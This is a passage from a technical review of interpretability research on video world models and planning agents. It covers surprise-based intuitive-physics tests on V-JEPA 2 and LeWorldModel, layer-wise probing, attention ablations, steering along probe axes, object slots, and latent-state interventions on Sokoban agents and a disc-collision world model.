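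### Would a child's view of the world help?

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, far more than any infant sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether the kind of video matters more than the amount. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In their tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, a pixel-predicting model trained on the children's videos scored 53%, and Garrido's model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%.

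Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough. Children also act on the world and feel their own movements, which may help them learn physics. The idea is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from simpler explanations. All four models scored near chance, so the experiment could have missed a benefit from the children's videos if something else, such as short memory, limited every model. This is a real possibility, because the tutorial-trained model had scored above 70% on the original IntPhys. The children's recordings are also a small sample of what a child sees.

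Su and colleagues also noticed that the surprise curves for possible and impossible versions of a scene were nearly the same, even when the model chose correctly. A tiny difference in average surprise can decide the comparison, which makes the result sensitive to noise.

### Teleported objects and changed colours

Maes and colleagues ran a violation-of-expectation test on LeWorldModel. Halfway through episodes from TwoRoom, PushT and the robot-arm task, they either abruptly changed an object's colour or moved objects to random positions. Moving the objects raised the model's surprise significantly in all three tasks (p < 0.01), while the colour changes had a weaker, non-significant effect. Maes and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. PLDM and DINO-WM responded to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and PushT, but neither gave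 a consistently significant response on the robot-arm task.

Teleportation is easy to detect because LeWorldModel's latent state represents positions well, so moving an object across the scene changes the state a lot. Even a rule that always predicted "no change since the last frame" would produce a spike in prediction error. The teleportation test therefore shows that the model predicts continuous movement, but it doesn't test solidity, support or memory for hidden objects.

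It is also unclear how a good model should respond to a colour change. Maes and colleagues treat a weak response as a good sign, while Garrido and colleagues count colour constancy among the physical concepts a model should have learned. In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, Khan (2026) trained LeWorldModel on video from a farm robot. Swapping colours raised the model's surprise by 0.092, and suddenly changing the brightness raised it by 0.114. The average increase across all the alterations, including teleportation, was 0.067. Khan counts these responses as physical understanding, because light and colour outdoors don't normally jump from one frame to the next.

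Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, measured how LeWorldModel's error responds to colour in 256 PushT episodes. They compared a 60-degree shift in hue with a change of action that altered the image by a similar amount. Giving the model the reverse of the true action raised its error by 0.245, and the shift in hue raised it by more. In 233 episodes, painting the block blue, the colour of the agent, produced a larger error than painting it orange. A test with one abrupt colour change, like the one Maes and colleagues ran, could therefore give a different result with another colour.

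### A sphere that stops and a sphere that falls

Hristov and colleagues also built a test in which the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another. A sphere falls towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap in it:

| | Sphere stops at the platform | Sphere falls past it |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Platform with a gap | Impossible | Possible |

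They rendered 256 variations with different sphere sizes, colours and camera positions. V-JEPA 2 received one second of each clip, ending just before the sphere reached the platform, and predicted the next three seconds. They used 24 separate variations to choose a single error threshold, which they then used to flag impossible clips. The table shows the results for clips with unaltered colours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips correctly passed and the share of impossible clips correctly flagged.

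| | Solid platform | Gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for impossible clips minus error for possible ones | −0.0067 | +0.0069 | – |
| Possible clips wrongly flagged | 100% | 37.9% | 69.0% |
| Impossible clips missed | 45.7% | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27.1% | 80.7% | 53.9% |

On average, stopping produced a larger error than falling in both settings, whether or not it was possible. A simple calculation separates the two influences. Let $\tau$ be the extra error when the sphere stops and $\delta$ the extra error when the event is impossible. If these effects add, then

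$$-\tau + \delta = -0.0067, \qquad \tau + \delta = 0.0069$$

which gives $\tau = 0.0068$ and $\delta = 0.0001$. The type of movement accounts for nearly all of the difference, and the effect of impossibility is too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiment doesn't show why stopping produces more error. V-JEPA 2 may predict that the sphere will keep falling whatever is below it, much as Dreamer 3 predicted a normal gait on slippery ground. A post-hoc decoder could test this by showing where the model predicts the sphere will be.

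In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues took 192 simulated videos of colliding and toppling objects, cut them into 16-frame windows and replaced each window with copies of one of its own frames. Nothing moves in these still clips, so they can't break a law of motion. Yet about 84% of the original windows had a prediction error no higher than the average of their still versions. A high error is reasonable for a frozen clip because such clips are unusual, but it doesn't reflect a violation of physics. Shifting the hue of an entire clip slightly lowered the error. In these two tests, the encoder processed the whole window before prediction, so information about later frames could leak into the context. The sphere test didn't have this problem.

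V-JEPA 2's latent states contain some information about whether an event is possible, but it is faint. On IntPhys 2, a linear probe on these states separated possible from impossible clips with 57.9% accuracy, while probes on VideoMAE2 and on simple pixel statistics scored 49.2% and 50.0%. A similar probe identified, with 97.7% accuracy, which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received. The two results aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% on the first task and 25% on the second. On clips with unaltered colours, accuracy at separating possible from impossible events fell to 54.8%, and the probe's lead over pixel statistics could have been due to chance.

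### Comparing pairs and setting a threshold

Impossible events are harder to detect with a threshold on surprise than by comparing matched clips. Both clips in a matched pair have the same background, lighting and objects, so whatever these add to the error cancels out. With a threshold, the impossible event has to raise the error enough to be distinguished from ordinary differences between scenes. In the object-permanence clips of IntPhys, the impossible event raised average surprise by 0.008, less than the standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016 between videos.

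Garrido and colleagues measured both abilities on IntPhys's private test set. The table gives error rates in per cent. For single videos, the error rate is the chance that a randomly chosen possible video scores higher than a randomly chosen impossible one, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Object permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, average surprise | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
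| Pairs, maximum surprise | 4.4 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Single videos, average surprise | 38.3 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Single videos, maximum surprise | 19.2 | 21.9 | 29.7 |
| People, single videos | 24.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 |

Average prediction error works almost perfectly for pairs of videos but poorly for single videos, where it mostly reflects how hard the whole scene is to predict. Maximum prediction error works better for single videos because it depends on one moment. In a pair, however, that moment may be an ordinary event that occurs in both clips, such as an object entering the scene.

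The poor threshold results from Hristov and colleagues are therefore compatible with V-JEPA's high scores on pairs. The reversal on the solid platform is more serious because the paired comparison fails there too. Matching the clips removes the effect of the background but not of the movement, since the two clips have to show different outcomes. IntPhys addresses this by using sets of four clips, on which a model that simply prefers one outcome scores 50%. V-JEPA's 98% is therefore still evidence that its predictions reflect object permanence, continuity and shape constancy, at least in simple scenes with short occlusions.

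The 98.1% score for support on GRASP is less secure. If most of its impossible clips show objects hovering and most of its possible ones show them falling, a model whose prediction error is larger when objects stop would score very well without representing support at all. V-JEPA 2 behaved this way over the gap. Hristov and colleagues tested a different model from Garrido's, so rerunning the sphere test on the original V-JEPA would help show whether the same bias explains the 98.1%.

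The evidence still supports the conclusion that LeWorldModel's predictions depend on actions and continuous movement. Reversing the action while keeping the outcome the same raised the prediction error in both TwoRoom and PushT. But the claim that the model responds more to physical changes than to visual ones doesn't hold up, because its error responds strongly to colour.

Someone monitoring a running agent usually has no matched clip for comparison, so they need a threshold for surprise. They should check its false alarms and misses separately in each kind of situation, as the sphere experiment shows. V-JEPA 2's surprise looked like a usable detector over the gap, but the same threshold flagged every normal landing on the solid platform.

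The part of the prediction that the score covers also matters. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most tests combine surprise over large areas of the image or long stretches of time, so a high score may come from something other than the impossible event. Results also depend on the choice of layer. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 did best on a surprise test with latent states from the middle of its encoder rather than the end.

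## Where and in what form do video encoders hold physical information?

A video encoder processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can probe the output of any of them. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and every layer of VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels. Both encoders divide a clip into patches that each span 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and they hold a vector for each patch. In the Large version of V-JEPA 2, each vector has 1,024 numbers, and 24 layers update it in turn. The layers use attention to pass information between patches.

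### A jump one third of the way through

The first task was to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones in IntPhys. For each layer, the researchers averaged all patch vectors and trained a linear probe on the average.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stayed close to 50% in the early layers, then rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle third and declined toward the output. Probes for object permanence, shape constancy and continuity all followed this pattern. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions didn't do so reliably. Joseph and colleagues call the region of the jump the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy also jumped for detecting shuffled frames, but not for counting objects, classifying photographs or recognising everyday actions.

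The jump marks a change in the form of information that was already present. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so anything a late layer contains about the clip must already be present in earlier layers. When the researchers trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer's output, even the one trained on the first layer did well on a surprise test, because a predictor, unlike a linear probe, can do the missing processing itself.

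Probing only the last layer would therefore underestimate the physical information the encoder computes. But V-JEPA 2's predictor receives the encoder's final output, so a high probe score at a middle layer doesn't show that the predictor's forecasts benefit from that information.

### Speed first, direction later

Joseph and colleagues simulated a ball rolling across a floor, seen from above, to find out which quantities become readable at the jump. Their 392 clips, each two thirds of a second long, combined eight directions of motion, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Probes recovered speed from the earliest layers but recovered direction reliably only at the jump.

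Before the jump, traces of the ball's direction were tied to particular places in the frame, and a probe trained on one half of the frame did poorly on the other. After the jump, a probe trained on one half worked on both, and the ball's direction could be read from single patches in many parts of the frame. Finding the ball's direction in a patch therefore doesn't show that the ball is there.

Direction probes can also succeed without detecting motion. In one *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) test, an object's position at the first time step was enough to predict its direction. A linear probe on SigLIP, an encoder for still images, scored 97.4%, almost as high as V-JEPA's 98.8%. The rolling-ball clips avoid this shortcut because their starting positions don't depend on direction.

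The result for acceleration is less secure. Probes recovered it from early layers too, and the researchers conclude that the model doesn't have to compute velocity first. But in these clips the ball always started at rest and accelerated steadily for the same time $T$, so its average speed was

$$\bar v = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a\, T$$

Acceleration $a$ was a fixed multiple of average speed, so a probe could have recovered it perfectly from speed alone. Clips in which balls start at different speeds would separate the two.

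Scenes with several objects were much harder to read. On CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding shapes, the jump appeared at the same depth, but R-squared for the velocity of individual objects stayed well below 0.5.

### Two abilities in separate subspaces

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, which might mean that the model judges plausibility from a stored direction, as a physics engine would. To test this, the researchers collected the axes along which probes read each quantity and measured how much of one set lay within the other:

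$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\dim B}, \qquad \text{expected by chance} = \frac{\dim A}{d}$$

Here $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ hold the two sets of axes and $d$ is the length of the latent vector. At layer 8 of the Large model, the direction probes covered 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%. Speed and plausibility also overlapped no more than expected by chance.

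These results are good evidence against a single variable that serves both tasks. The model could still compute plausibility from direction and store the result along different axes.

### Suppressing local attention

In the layers around the jump, some attention heads draw mostly on patches close by in space and time. To test whether this local processing matters, Joseph and colleagues set attention to nearby patches to zero in those layers only and rescaled the remaining attention. A time step in the table is two frames.

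| Attention removed | Direction, R-squared | Possible or impossible | Photograph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of the above | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Removing only the nearby patches or only the nearby moments barely affected direction, but removing both nearly erased it. The model can evidently recover direction from either one. Photograph classification hardly changed, so the intervention didn't simply break the encoder.

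The researchers conclude that the two physical tasks share a mechanism. The table only partly supports this, because the tasks failed under different conditions. Removing three time steps reduced plausibility judgments almost to guessing but left direction readable. The combined removal did far more damage to direction. Removing an equal amount of long-range attention from the same layers would show whether the tasks depend on local attention in particular.

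### Dozens of axes for one quantity

Inside the layers near the jump, many individual units respond most strongly to one direction of motion and less to others, following a smooth wave:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta$$

Here $y$ is the unit's activity and $\theta$ is the ball's direction. The preferred directions of different units cover the full circle, much like those of motion-sensitive neurons in the primate visual cortex. But changing only the part of the representation that forms this circle didn't effectively change the direction a probe decoded.

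To count how many axes carry direction, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed its axes from the latent states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until probes failed. Probes could still decode direction after roughly 40 to 50 removals near the jump and up to 80 near the output, and could decode plausibility through about 20 removals.

They then tried to make every clip look as if the ball were moving at 90°. With the probes' axes in the columns of $V$, they replaced a latent state's coordinates along those axes and kept the remainder $x_\perp$:

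$$x^* = V c^* + x_\perp$$

where $c^*$ are the coordinates for which all the probes give the target angle. Steering along one probe's axes left an average error of more than 80°. That is almost no effect, since the eight directions are on average 90° from the target. Steering along all of them reduced the error to less than 0.5°.

The half-degree figure overstates the control this gives, because the method chooses coordinates that make those same probes output the target. In a stricter test, the researchers used a new probe trained on different clips. Steering with 20 probes reduced the new probe's average error relative to the target from 82.9° to 11.9°, but with one to five probes the error stayed above 50°. The intervention therefore changed direction information that other probes can read. However, the researchers did not run the predictor on the altered states, so the experiments don't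 show that V-JEPA 2 would forecast a ball moving in the new direction.

An example shows why a single axis has so little effect. Suppose a latent state held 20 equal copies of a ball's speed and a probe read their average. Any one copy would give the speed accurately, but changing it from 2 to 6 metres per second would move the probe's reading only from 2.0 to 2.2.

Dozens of other axes would have worked as well, so a successful probe doesn't identify a single direction variable. The model may still use direction even if altering one axis has no effect, and deleting one axis doesn't remove the information. In language models, by contrast, researchers can often control even complex behaviour, such as refusing a request, along a single axis.

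Moving a latent state in a straight line may also be the wrong way to change it. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's latent states trace smooth curves over clips filmed by a moving camera. They compared moving a state in a straight line between two moments with moving it along a curve fitted to the states in between. The curved path stayed closer to real states in nearly every layer tested. This result is partly built in, because they fitted the curve to the same states they used to measure closeness, but it does show that a straight path can pass through states the encoder doesn't produce for that clip.

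### Why other studies find later or flatter curves

Three other 2026 studies looked for physical information layer by layer and got different results. Musa and colleagues used linear probes on the same two families of encoder but took their clips from IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training: predicting latent states (V-JEPA), reconstructing pixels (VideoMAE) and generating video by diffusion (LTX-Video). *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) probed a small 12-layer VideoMAE.

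| | Clips | Layers probed | Where plausibility was most readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* | IntPhys | All | Middle third, at 85–95% |
| Musa and colleagues | IntPhys 2 | All | Nowhere; near chance throughout |
| Punzo and colleagues | IntPhys 2 and MVP | Four | Usually halfway through or later |
| Alam | IntPhys | All | Nearly flat over the first six layers, at 67–70% |

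Comparing the first two rows best isolates the effect of the dataset, because the encoders and the type of probe are much the same. The jump disappears on the harder scenes of IntPhys 2. It therefore marks the point at which V-JEPA 2 can distinguish the simple violations in IntPhys, rather than a general point at which it starts to represent physics.

Punzo and colleagues did find a signal in IntPhys 2, probably because they scored it differently. They counted a scene as correct if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 got 38.6% of scenes right, compared with 16.7% for random ranking. Musa and colleagues compared clips across different scenes, where differences in background can hide a weak signal. The same problem arises when an inspector sets a threshold on surprise.

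The later peaks in Punzo's study have several possible causes. Its probes read only the layers at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth, so they couldn't locate a jump at one third. At 25% depth, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys 2, which is chance, so the signal appears somewhere after that point. The type of probe also affects the score. On MVP, a collection of closely matched pairs of videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 47.9% with a linear probe, 86.3% with an MLP and 94.4% with a probe that applies attention to the separate patches. Much of the information was evidently present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

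Even a high score on IntPhys 2 may not mean that an encoder represents how events unfold over time. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames, the scores of two of the three probes on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA, did not change at all. Training a probe on random labels lowered scores to around chance, so the attention probe's success did not come from its capacity alone.

Alam's flatter curve fits the finding that smaller VideoMAE models lack a reliable jump, but Alam's probing procedure could also have produced it. Matched IntPhys clips look nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one clip of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises scenes will mislabel the second clip and score below 50%. Alam reversed the predictions of any probe that scored below 50% and reported the reversed accuracy, so a memorising probe that was right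 30% of the time would be reported as 70% accurate, even at the first layer. Alam's splits balanced the labels, whereas Joseph and colleagues used grouped splits, which can keep related clips together.

Alam also steered the model by adding a multiple of the layer-5 probe's own weight vector $w$ to every patch. If the probe computes $\sigma(w^\top f + b)$ from the average patch $f$, then

$$w^\top\!\left(f + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = w^\top f + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

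A large enough $\alpha$ will push the probe's output to "impossible" whatever the model represents, and a large enough negative one will push it to "possible". The experiment found both effects. Steering after layer 5 had no effect because a change at layer 6 can't reach a probe that reads layer 5. Alam instead takes this as a sign that the physical representation is localised at layer 5. A separately trained probe at the last layer, or the pixels VideoMAE reconstructs, would give a real test.

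The dataset, probe and model therefore all contribute to the differences, and the dataset has the clearest effect. None of the four studies contradicts the claim that IntPhys violations are easy to read from V-JEPA 2 about a third of the way through the network.

### Objects spread across patches

Ordinary video and image encoders have no designated place for each object. They could still record which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this in image encoders with a probe that takes two patches, $x$ and $y$, and estimates whether they show the same object:

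$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

On DINOv2, whose features the planner DINO-WM uses, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". On MAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels, the probe reached only 76.3%. Removing this information from DINOv2's internal states worsened its performance on other tasks, so the encoder uses the information.

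The grouping is weaker than 90% suggests. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's confidence falls with the distance $d$ between two patches of the same object:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For the largest objects, the probe's score on DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, fell from 0.74 for neighbouring patches to 0.50 for the most distant ones. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. Using such a probe to outline objects could split a long table into pieces or merge two similar cups into one.

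Video encoders have even more trouble with objects that go out of sight. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2 and tested whether the predicted latent states for the hidden region were closer to those of a scene with the ball or without it. Immediately after the ball vanished, the Huge version's prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. After 0.27 seconds, this was true in no cases, although a faint trace of the ball remained.

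The encoder kept information about the ball after a box closed over it. For 3.5 seconds, probes could still read the box's contents from its patches, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00. But when Xie and Alanwar opened the box after about half a second and applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, the probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes. Someone who probed only the encoder would have wrongly concluded that the model predicts the ball will still be there.

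The way the researchers hid the ball partly explains this. They left most of the frame visible, whereas V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90% of each clip hidden. With that much hidden, the Huge version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes still lost it quickly. All the scenes were also simple renderings.

### One slot per object

Object-centred models give each object its own vector, called a slot. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) takes slots from a frozen encoder in which the slots compete for patches. Training hides an object's slot at every past moment except the first, and the model has to infer the missing states from the other objects.

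On PushT, this model plans with 768 numbers (six vectors of 128), while DINO-WM uses 75,264. It succeeded in 88.7% of attempts, compared with 91.3% for DINO-WM and 76.0% for the same slot model trained without hiding objects. Hiding up to four objects in training also raised accuracy from 47.7% to 68.8% on CLEVRER questions about what would have happened if an object had been absent. With a different slot encoder, hiding four lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 34.1%, so the benefit depends on how well the slots capture the objects.

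If the block has its own slot, a probe for its angle needs to search only 128 numbers, and an inspector can edit that slot to change the block without altering the other slots. The model's attention from one slot to another also suggests which objects it uses to predict which. Nam and colleagues found that this attention concentrated on the physically relevant objects in a few scenes with several colliding bodies.

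By "causal" they mean that one object's past helps to predict another's future, not that the model has found the true causes. They haven't checked the attention patterns against scenes with known causes. The numbers inside a slot still need interpreting, and they could encode direction as redundantly as V-JEPA 2 does.

A slot may not have the role its label suggests, either. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) built a synthetic world with four objects and three irrelevant variables that happened to vary with the agent's actions during training. A model designed to send each action into a single slot sent it into an irrelevant one in every test case. Prediction error didn't reveal the problem, since the model with the lowest error did not represent where an action enters.

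Resani and Shi corrected this by running the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once without, and training the model on which slot changed first. It then picked the right object in 99.95% of cases. An inspector with access to a simulator can use the same comparison on a finished model to check whether only the slot labelled "block" changes when the block moves.

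## What do interventions on latent states reveal about why an agent acts?

Suppose an agent slides a paddle to catch a falling ball. Its latent state contains two identical copies of the ball's horizontal position, $z_1$ and $z_2$, but the actor reads only $z_1$. A probe on either copy recovers the position perfectly, so probing can't show which one the actor uses. Intervening on each copy separately can show this. If an inspector adds 10 pixels to $z_1$, the paddle stops 10 pixels too far to the right, whereas adding 10 pixels to $z_2$ changes nothing.

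The inspector still has to choose the right edit. A ridge probe trained on both copies splits its weight evenly between them:

$$\hat y = \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} z_2$$

The smallest edit that raises this reading by 10 pixels raises both copies by 10, and the paddle moves. This shows that the actor uses something along the probe's direction, but it doesn't reveal that the actor doesn't use $z_2$. Adding 20 pixels to $z_2$ alone would also raise the reading by 10, but the paddle wouldn't move. A changed probe reading therefore doesn't show that an edit altered anything the agent uses.

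### What a convincing edit has to do

An inspector should predict the change in behaviour before making the edit. "The paddle will move" is a weak prediction, because many kinds of damage could make it move. "The paddle will stop 10 pixels further right" is much less likely to come true by accident.

Unrelated edits of the same size should not have the same effect. Researchers often use random edits as a control, but these are a weak control when the latent state is large. The edit to both copies has a length of $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14.1$. In a state of 192 numbers, a random edit of that length typically changes $z_1$ by only $14.1/\sqrt{192} \approx 1$ pixel. An edit to the wrong target, such as the stored position of another object, is a stricter control because it also changes something the model represents.

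The edit should also have few side effects. If the paddle moves as predicted but the agent can't catch the next ball, the edit may have disrupted the actor as well as moving the ball.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. If the actor averaged the two copies, changing one would move the paddle only half as far as expected. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Editing the model's stored board at one layer changed the moves it predicted, but editing several layers worked better.

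### A Sokoban agent that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's internal plans control its moves in the puzzle Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

This agent learned from rewards and has no explicit world model, since no part of it was trained to predict future observations. Its plans are still useful evidence because they contain predictions about its future moves and their effects on the boxes, and the researchers tested whether changing those predictions changes its actions. The same kind of test would work on Dreamer's actor, which also chooses actions from a recurrent latent state without running a search.

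The network has three recurrent layers, each of which updates its state three times before every move. Each state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, if it ever does.

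Each probe chooses between up, down, left, right and never, and the correct answer comes from the rest of the recorded episode. Probes that read the 32 numbers for a single square did far better than probes that read the raw board, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores each part of the plan at the matching place in its grid.

Decoding all the squares together produces a map of arrows. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then switched to a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it planned for a box. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves.

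To change a plan, they added a probe's vector for class $k$ to the state at the chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. At every step they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test a box's route, each set made from 25 designs in eight orientations. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five probes.

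| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors clearly worked better, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. Because only two routes were available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the long one. The result for box routes at layer 3 is the hardest to explain this way, because random vectors almost never worked there. Adding the vector for a wrong direction at the same squares would be a stricter control.

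Two other observations suggest that the edits changed the plan and not just the next move. In the examples shown, the arrows decoded after an edit traced the long route. The agent also went on to finish the level, which a badly disrupted network would be unlikely to do.

### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and found that much of its plan can be read without a probe. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction or one of several directions. The network's weights show how it builds a route:

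1. Filters that respond to the agent, boxes and targets activate path channels on or beside them.
2. Plan extension kernels, which are weights connecting neighbouring squares, lengthen the route forward from a box and backward from a target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, so another route can emerge.
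4. Where routes for the near future compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers set the weights between two competing channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

This account also explains why the agent usually takes the shorter route, since the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues found no total penalty for each route stored in the path channels, although the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. They used this explanation of route choice to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, which enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

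One experiment tested whether the path channels matter for solving levels by erasing their memory at each step, so that the network had to recompute them from the latest observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

In another test, they edited channels to make the agent take an action other than the one it was about to take, and compared the results with edits based on probes:

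| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, two groups | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes score lower because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, like $z_2$ in the toy agent. The agent-movement channels score low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, while the test included all moves. The next-action channels score highest but explain the least, because they hold the move the network has already selected, and editing them changes the action without showing what led to it.

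The agent-movement probe's 20.7% success rate is also much lower than the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved. The two studies used different networks, measures of success and levels of difficulty. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that Bush's team used simple levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. An intervention's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the situations in which researchers tried it.

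### Changing a whole imagined future

An edit can produce the desired output without changing the state the model uses for its next computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that after a model was trained to keep a running value in an editable place, changing that value made the model apply its next operation to the new value. Ordinary steering didn't recreate the natural state in this way. Replacing the activation at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers.

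For a world model, the comparable test is to edit the latent state once and check the whole rollout that follows. The interventions on IRIS and on video encoders measured only immediate predictions or probe readings. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the full-rollout test as its criterion.

Their simulation contains two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. The world model receives noisy numbers for positions and velocities and keeps a recurrent state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen wanted to change one component of a disc's velocity inside this state. They collected 1,024 pairs of states, one computed after the model saw the real velocity and one after it saw an altered velocity. From the differences they extracted four directions, the columns of $U_4$. They then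 fitted a linear formula for how far to move along each one:

$$z^* = z + U_4 c, \qquad c = W^\top \tilde x + b$$

Here $\tilde x$ contains the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change. The formula doesn't receive the state that the model would compute from observations of the altered velocity. After a single edit, the model predicted 12 steps without observations or further corrections. Liu and Chen compared these predictions with the simulator's altered future.

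They developed the method on three trained copies of the model, where four directions were enough but one or two weren't. They didn't test three directions. The next table shows how often the edited rollouts met all the criteria in three new copies.

| | No contact between the discs | Discs touch in the original future |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Copy 2 | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Copy 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

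The third copy fell short of the required rate in the cases without contact, but Liu and Chen had decided beforehand to count two successful copies out of three as a replication. Random edits of equal length passed in none of the copies, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time didn't reproduce the effect. Edits along the same four directions also changed both components of a disc's velocity at once in a median of 90.1% of cases, although the formula had been fitted only to changes in one component.

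Edits to position failed even though the edited rollouts met the basic accuracy test in all three development copies, because rollouts with a random edit or no edit also met it. The requested shifts were at most 0.2 units, in an arena where a disc's centre can range over 9.5 units, so the original future was probably close enough to the requested one to pass.

In a follow-up, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked what happens to a velocity edit after it enters the model. One step later, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change was still in the original four directions. It had moved into other directions, which they could predict by multiplying together the model's local responses to small changes:

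$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$$

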